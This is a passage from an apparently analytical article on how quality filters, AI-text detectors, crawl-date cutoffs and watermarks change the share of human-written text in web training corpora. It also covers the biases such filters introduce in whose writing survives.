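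Rewriting a page with a language model can help it pass a quality filter. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) used a Qwen model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving their information. The average score rose with all three classifiers they tested, including from 1.19 to 1.49 with FineWeb-Edu's. About 5 to 7 percent of the pages scored below the usual threshold of 3 before rewriting but passed afterward. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas they examined.

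The ratings that trained the classifier may be part of the cause. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to rate 100 pages using the same instructions as a Llama model, and the students' scores were 0.77 points lower. The researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed most when rewritten, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected machine-made text from tools that website owners use to waste AI crawlers' time or feed them errors, and ran it through their own reproductions of public filtering pipelines. Whether a page survived depended on its format, and no pipeline removed text because it was false. One tool produces faulty text in the style of technical documentation. DCLM's classifier scored 42.6 percent of that text above its threshold, compared with 11.2 percent of real English pages from the raw crawl.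 The full DCLM pipeline removed nearly all of both the faulty text and the real crawl.

These pages are unlike the blog posts and shop pages that make up most synthetic text on the web, so the percentages don't apply to that text. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents in the published FineWeb dataset and found one page from these tools, confirming that such pages can get through filtering in practice.

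### Crawls before and after ChatGPT

An early comparison seemed to show that developers could ignore synthetic text in web crawls. For its 2024 *FineWeb* report, Hugging Face trained two 1.8-billion-parameter models on text from each of the 96 crawls in the dataset and compared their benchmark scores. Models trained on the latest crawls did well. To see whether synthetic text might be the reason, the team counted words and phrases that ChatGPT often used, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry". Their frequency was roughly constant until a crawl in early 2023 and then rose steeply.

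Hugging Face concluded only that synthetic text did not seem to harm the models drastically, and warned that larger training runs might turn out differently. The team could not tell from the phrase count how much of the text was synthetic, and the crawls differed in other ways that it could not explain.

The comparison is now mainly of historical interest. Since then, the synthetic share of crawlable pages has risen to about a quarter, and the mixing experiments have shown that a moderate share of rewritten text can improve a model's predictions. Developers who choose filters by benchmark scores, which don't measure opinions, therefore have little reason to remove synthetic text.

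### The human share after filtering

Let k be the fraction of human text that a filter keeps and m the fraction of synthetic text that it keeps. Out of the whole corpus, an amount hk of human text and (1−h)m of synthetic text remain, so the new human share is

h_filtered = hk / (hk + (1−h)m)

The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

h_filtered / (1−h_filtered) = h/(1−h) × k/m

A filter's effect on the human share, h, depends only on the ratio k/m. A filter that keeps 5 percent of each kind of text shrinks the corpus to a twentieth of its size but leaves h unchanged.

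Human text becomes the majority after filtering only if k/m exceeds (1−h)/h, where h is the human share before filtering, and k and m are the fractions of human and synthetic text that the filter keeps. At h = 0.1, the ratio k/m must be above 9. A filter that keeps 95 percent of human text and 5 percent of synthetic text has a ratio of 19 and raises the human share to 0.68. If it keeps 20 percent of the synthetic text instead, the ratio drops to 4.75 and the human share reaches only 0.35.

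| Filter | k | m | From h = 0.1 | From h = 0.2 | From h = 0.5 | From h = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very accurate detector | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Less accurate detector | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Detector with Open Pangram's English error rates | 0.955 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Filter that is indifferent to origin | any | same as k | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
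| Quality filter that favours rewritten text | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

The last row is an illustration based on FineWeb-Edu. Its filter keeps about 8 percent of all text, and rewriting brought roughly another 6 percent of pages above the threshold. If all synthetic pages benefited as much as those rewrites did, the human share would fall from 0.67 in the recent English web to 0.54 in the text the filter keeps.

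Even an imperfect filter can restore the right answer. In the running example at h = 0.1, the pooled preference for A is 0.45, although people choose A nine times in ten. The very accurate detector raises it to 0.74 and the less accurate one to 0.57, even though most of the text that passes the less accurate one is still synthetic. Both results assume that the option a text favours doesn't affect its chance of being kept.

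Filtering also tightens the Horowitz and Manski bounds. With a synthetic share of 0.9, more than 95 percent of the observed texts must express a view before the bounds prove that most people hold it. Filtering with the very accurate detector lowers that threshold to 66 percent.

A learner can estimate k by running pages from before 2022 through the filter, and m by running machine text of its own through it. The estimate of m is less reliable because the machine text on the web may come from different models and prompts. A developer who plans to subtract the machines' contribution should also measure the preferences expressed in the machine text that passes the filter, since they may differ from those in the machine text it removes.

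### Why the survivors are hard to remove

When a developer filters twice, the second filter faces a harder task in practice, because the first has already removed the easy cases. The combined ratio is therefore lower than it would be if the two filters' errors were independent. In that case their ratios would multiply, and two filters with a ratio of 4.75 each would have a combined ratio of about 23.

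Suppose that 80 percent of synthetic texts are obvious and 20 percent read much like human writing. A detector keeps 1 percent of the obvious ones, 95 percent of the humanlike ones and 95 percent of human texts. It therefore keeps 19.8 percent of all synthetic texts, and k/m is 0.95/0.198, or 4.8. Of the synthetic texts that remain, 96 percent are humanlike, so a second detector with the same weakness would keep 91 percent of the remaining synthetic texts and raise k/m only to 5.0. At h = 0.1, the human share would be 0.35 after one pass and 0.36 after two.

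A filter therefore moves the corpus closer to the worst case of the theorems, in which synthetic data has the same form as human data. Raising the threshold doesn't avoid the problem, because the remaining texts are by definition the ones the detector scores as most human. A different method helps only if it uses different evidence, such as the site a page comes from or the date it first appeared.

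Detectors also respond mainly to style, which does not reliably show whether a text expresses a human judgment. They may keep model-written text about a quarrel because it sounds personal, even if the verdict on who was at fault is the model's. They may also discard a text that a person dictated to a chatbot, although the verdict is entirely that person's own.

### Tests of filtering by origin

Filtering by origin has worked best in small retraining experiments. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) fine-tuned two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on Wikipedia articles. They trained each new generation on a mixture of the original articles and text from earlier generations, with the human share h at one half or one third. The training texts were not labelled as human or synthetic.

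Drayson and colleagues sampled the training data at random, giving each text a greater chance of selection the more likely it was to be human-written according to a detector, instead of deleting suspicious texts. The formula for the human share still applies, with k and m as the average weights of human and synthetic texts. The detector classified 86 percent of texts correctly when its training data included neither the subject areas nor the model that generated the machine text.

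Models trained on the whole mixture got worse from one generation to the next, while those trained on the weighted samples did not. At h = 1/3, the final models' perplexity on human text was 2 to 7 percent lower with weighting. At h = 0.5, the weighted models did better than models trained on the human articles alone. Drayson and colleagues attribute this to well-chosen synthetic text. Extra training may also have contributed, since their sampling drew about three times as many examples as there were human articles.

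These experiments measured how well models predict and write encyclopedia text, not what opinions they express. They also tested no values of h below 1/3, where k/m only has to exceed 2 for human text to be the majority.

A tool for screening whole corpora has less evidence behind it. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) compares a corpus with a sample of text from before generative AI, using three measures: the variety of its vocabulary, the frequency of rare word sequences, and how far three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. It combines these into a single score for the corpus's distance from the older sample. In a test on 36 tiny corpora, this score rose with the synthetic share (rank correlation 0.93), but variety of vocabulary alone did slightly better (0.97). The synthetic text in that test consisted of repetitive templates, which are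 much easier to spot than a current model's output.

Myakala and colleagues also tested whether removing suspicious text helps a model learn. They mixed statements of eight invented facts into a small corpus that was 70 percent synthetic (h = 0.3). The model learned nearly all the facts without filtering, so the experiment does not show whether filtering can repair damage from synthetic text. It does show that filtering too much can hurt learning, because removing three quarters of the corpus also removed some of the statements, and the model's recall fell from 100 to 75 percent in one version and from 88 to 63 percent in another.

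Judging whole sources may be more promising than judging single documents. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reports that the developers of the image model HunyuanImage 3.0 drop an entire data source when its share of AI-generated images passes a threshold, because detectors miss too many individual images.

A filter could also judge whole websites by counting how many of their pages a detector flags. If the detector flags 72 percent of synthetic pages and 4.5 percent of human ones, it would flag about 72 pages on a fully synthetic 100-page site, give or take 9, and 4 or 5 on a fully human one, give or take 4. A cutoff of 30 flagged pages would separate the two almost perfectly, even though the detector misses more than a quarter of synthetic pages. Counting pages helps less if the detector makes similar errors across a site, for example because one prompt produced every page. On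 sites with both human and synthetic pages, the cutoff would either discard human pages or keep synthetic ones.

Detectors can also fail completely in less-studied languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that one public detector wrongly flagged 81.4 percent of human-written Kazakh passages and tended to rate human text as more machine-like than machine text. Filtering a corpus with this detector would probably lower its share of human text.

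### Whose writing the filters remove

Raising h helps only if the remaining human text still represents people's views. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (*AboutMe*, 2024) tested this indirectly on 10.3 million websites. They used the sites' "about" pages to find out who ran each one, where they were and what they did. They then applied ten common quality and language filters to another page from each site.

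One of these filters is a set of simple rules that DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model and that FineWeb also uses. It removed 19 percent of pages from sites about law and 47 percent from sites about women's fashion. Among pages by individuals, it removed 16 percent of those by counsellors and by self-described atheists, and 38 percent of those by illustrators. Removal rates varied less by region, from 26 percent for Northern Europe to 31 percent for East Asia.

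The rules contain nothing about law or religion, but they favour continuous prose, which some groups publish more of than others. Lucy and colleagues found that quality classifiers also filtered partly by topic, and that language checks could discard English pages from countries where English is not the main language. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that filters trained on Wikipedia and on pages popular with Reddit users prefer text from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) notes that classifiers may remove good text written in dialect or colloquial language.

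Educational filters may be especially unsuitable for preparing a corpus from which to learn values. Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of text about education, history and politics than FineWeb, and a smaller share about entertainment, travel and business. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers, while those trained on FineWeb were better at predicting Reddit, 4chan and tweets in African American English. People express many of their everyday judgments in such informal writing, but some of it comes from the web's most abusive forums, which a developer may have good reason to exclude.

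Selection can change the apparent majority even if no synthetic text is present. Suppose that 60 percent of people condemn an act and the rest excuse it. If a filter keeps half of the texts that condemn the act, because many of them are short forum posts, and 90 percent of the texts that excuse it, the share that condemns it among the remaining human texts is

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.66 = 0.45

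Filtering breaks the contaminated-sampling assumption that the remaining human data is a fair sample. If a language model supplied the quality ratings, its preferences can also enter the corpus by influencing which people's writing is kept.

If we know how much the two survival rates can differ, we can calculate a range for how common a view was before filtering. If neither side's texts are more than 1.8 times as likely to survive as the other's, as in the example, filtering changes the odds by at most a factor of 1.8. A view expressed in 90 percent of the remaining human texts then had between 83 and 94 percent support in the unfiltered human text, and a view at 55 percent had between 40 and 69 percent.

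Website owners also remove text by blocking AI crawlers. According to figures cited by Zhang and colleagues, over 28 percent of the most actively maintained and important sources in an older web corpus became fully closed to these crawlers between 2023 and 2024. By July 2025, more than a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to block them. If sites with human authors block crawlers more often than sites that publish machine text in bulk, h falls in new crawls before any filter runs.

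### Using only text from before 2022

The most reliable way to filter text by origin is to keep only pages crawled before a cutoff date. Very little web text from before 2022 came from language models, so a corpus that ends then has an m close to 0 and a human share close to 1. FineWeb records the crawl date of every page, which makes this cutoff easy to apply. However, a crawl date shows only that a page existed by then, so the cutoff also removes older pages that the crawler first reached later.

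The drawback of using only older text is that the model learns the values of a past date. If support for a policy was 50 percent at the end of 2021 and has grown by 2 percentage points a year, an estimate from the older text is 10 points too low by the end of 2026, and collecting more of that text doesn't correct the error. The older text may contain almost nothing about questions that arose after the cutoff, such as how much an AI agent should do without asking its user.

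Whether old text is better than filtered new text depends on how fast opinions change and how much machines' choices differ from people's. In the running example at h = 0.1, filtering with the very accurate detector gave a preference of 0.74 when the truth was 0.9, so old text would be more accurate if opinion had moved by less than 16 points since the cutoff. If machines chose A with probability 0.85 instead of 0.4, the filtered corpus would be off by only 1.6 points, and it would be more accurate than old text once opinion had moved by more than that.

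A developer could also combine the two by estimating opinions from the old corpus and asking a few hundred people today some of the same questions. Prediction-powered inference would then correct the old estimates for the average change in opinion.

### Watermarks and marks of origin

Filtering would be easier if texts carried reliable signs of their origin. A watermark is a statistical signal that a developer builds into a model's output, for example by making the model choose slightly more often from a secret set of words. Anyone who can identify that set can test whether a long text contains more of these words than chance would explain.

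A watermark filter can keep nearly all human text, so its success depends on how much synthetic text still carries a readable mark. If k is 1, human text becomes the majority only when the filter recognizes more than 89 percent of the synthetic text at h = 0.1, or more than 75 percent at h = 0.2. Neither rate is likely unless most developers cooperate. People who run an open-weight model can leave the watermark out, and rewriting a text can erase it.

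The alternative is to mark human text, or to collect text only from sources with a known history. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) assembled eight terabytes of text by source and licence, and set a very low threshold when using DCLM's classifier to remove noise from its web pages. The aim was to avoid copyright problems, but a developer could choose sources for their human authorship in the same way.

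Such marks could work even if rare. If 5 percent of human texts and 0.5 percent of synthetic ones carried a mark of human authorship, keeping only marked texts would raise the human share from 10 percent to 53 percent. The corpus would shrink to about 1 percent of its size, and the remaining human texts would represent only the people who chose to mark their work.
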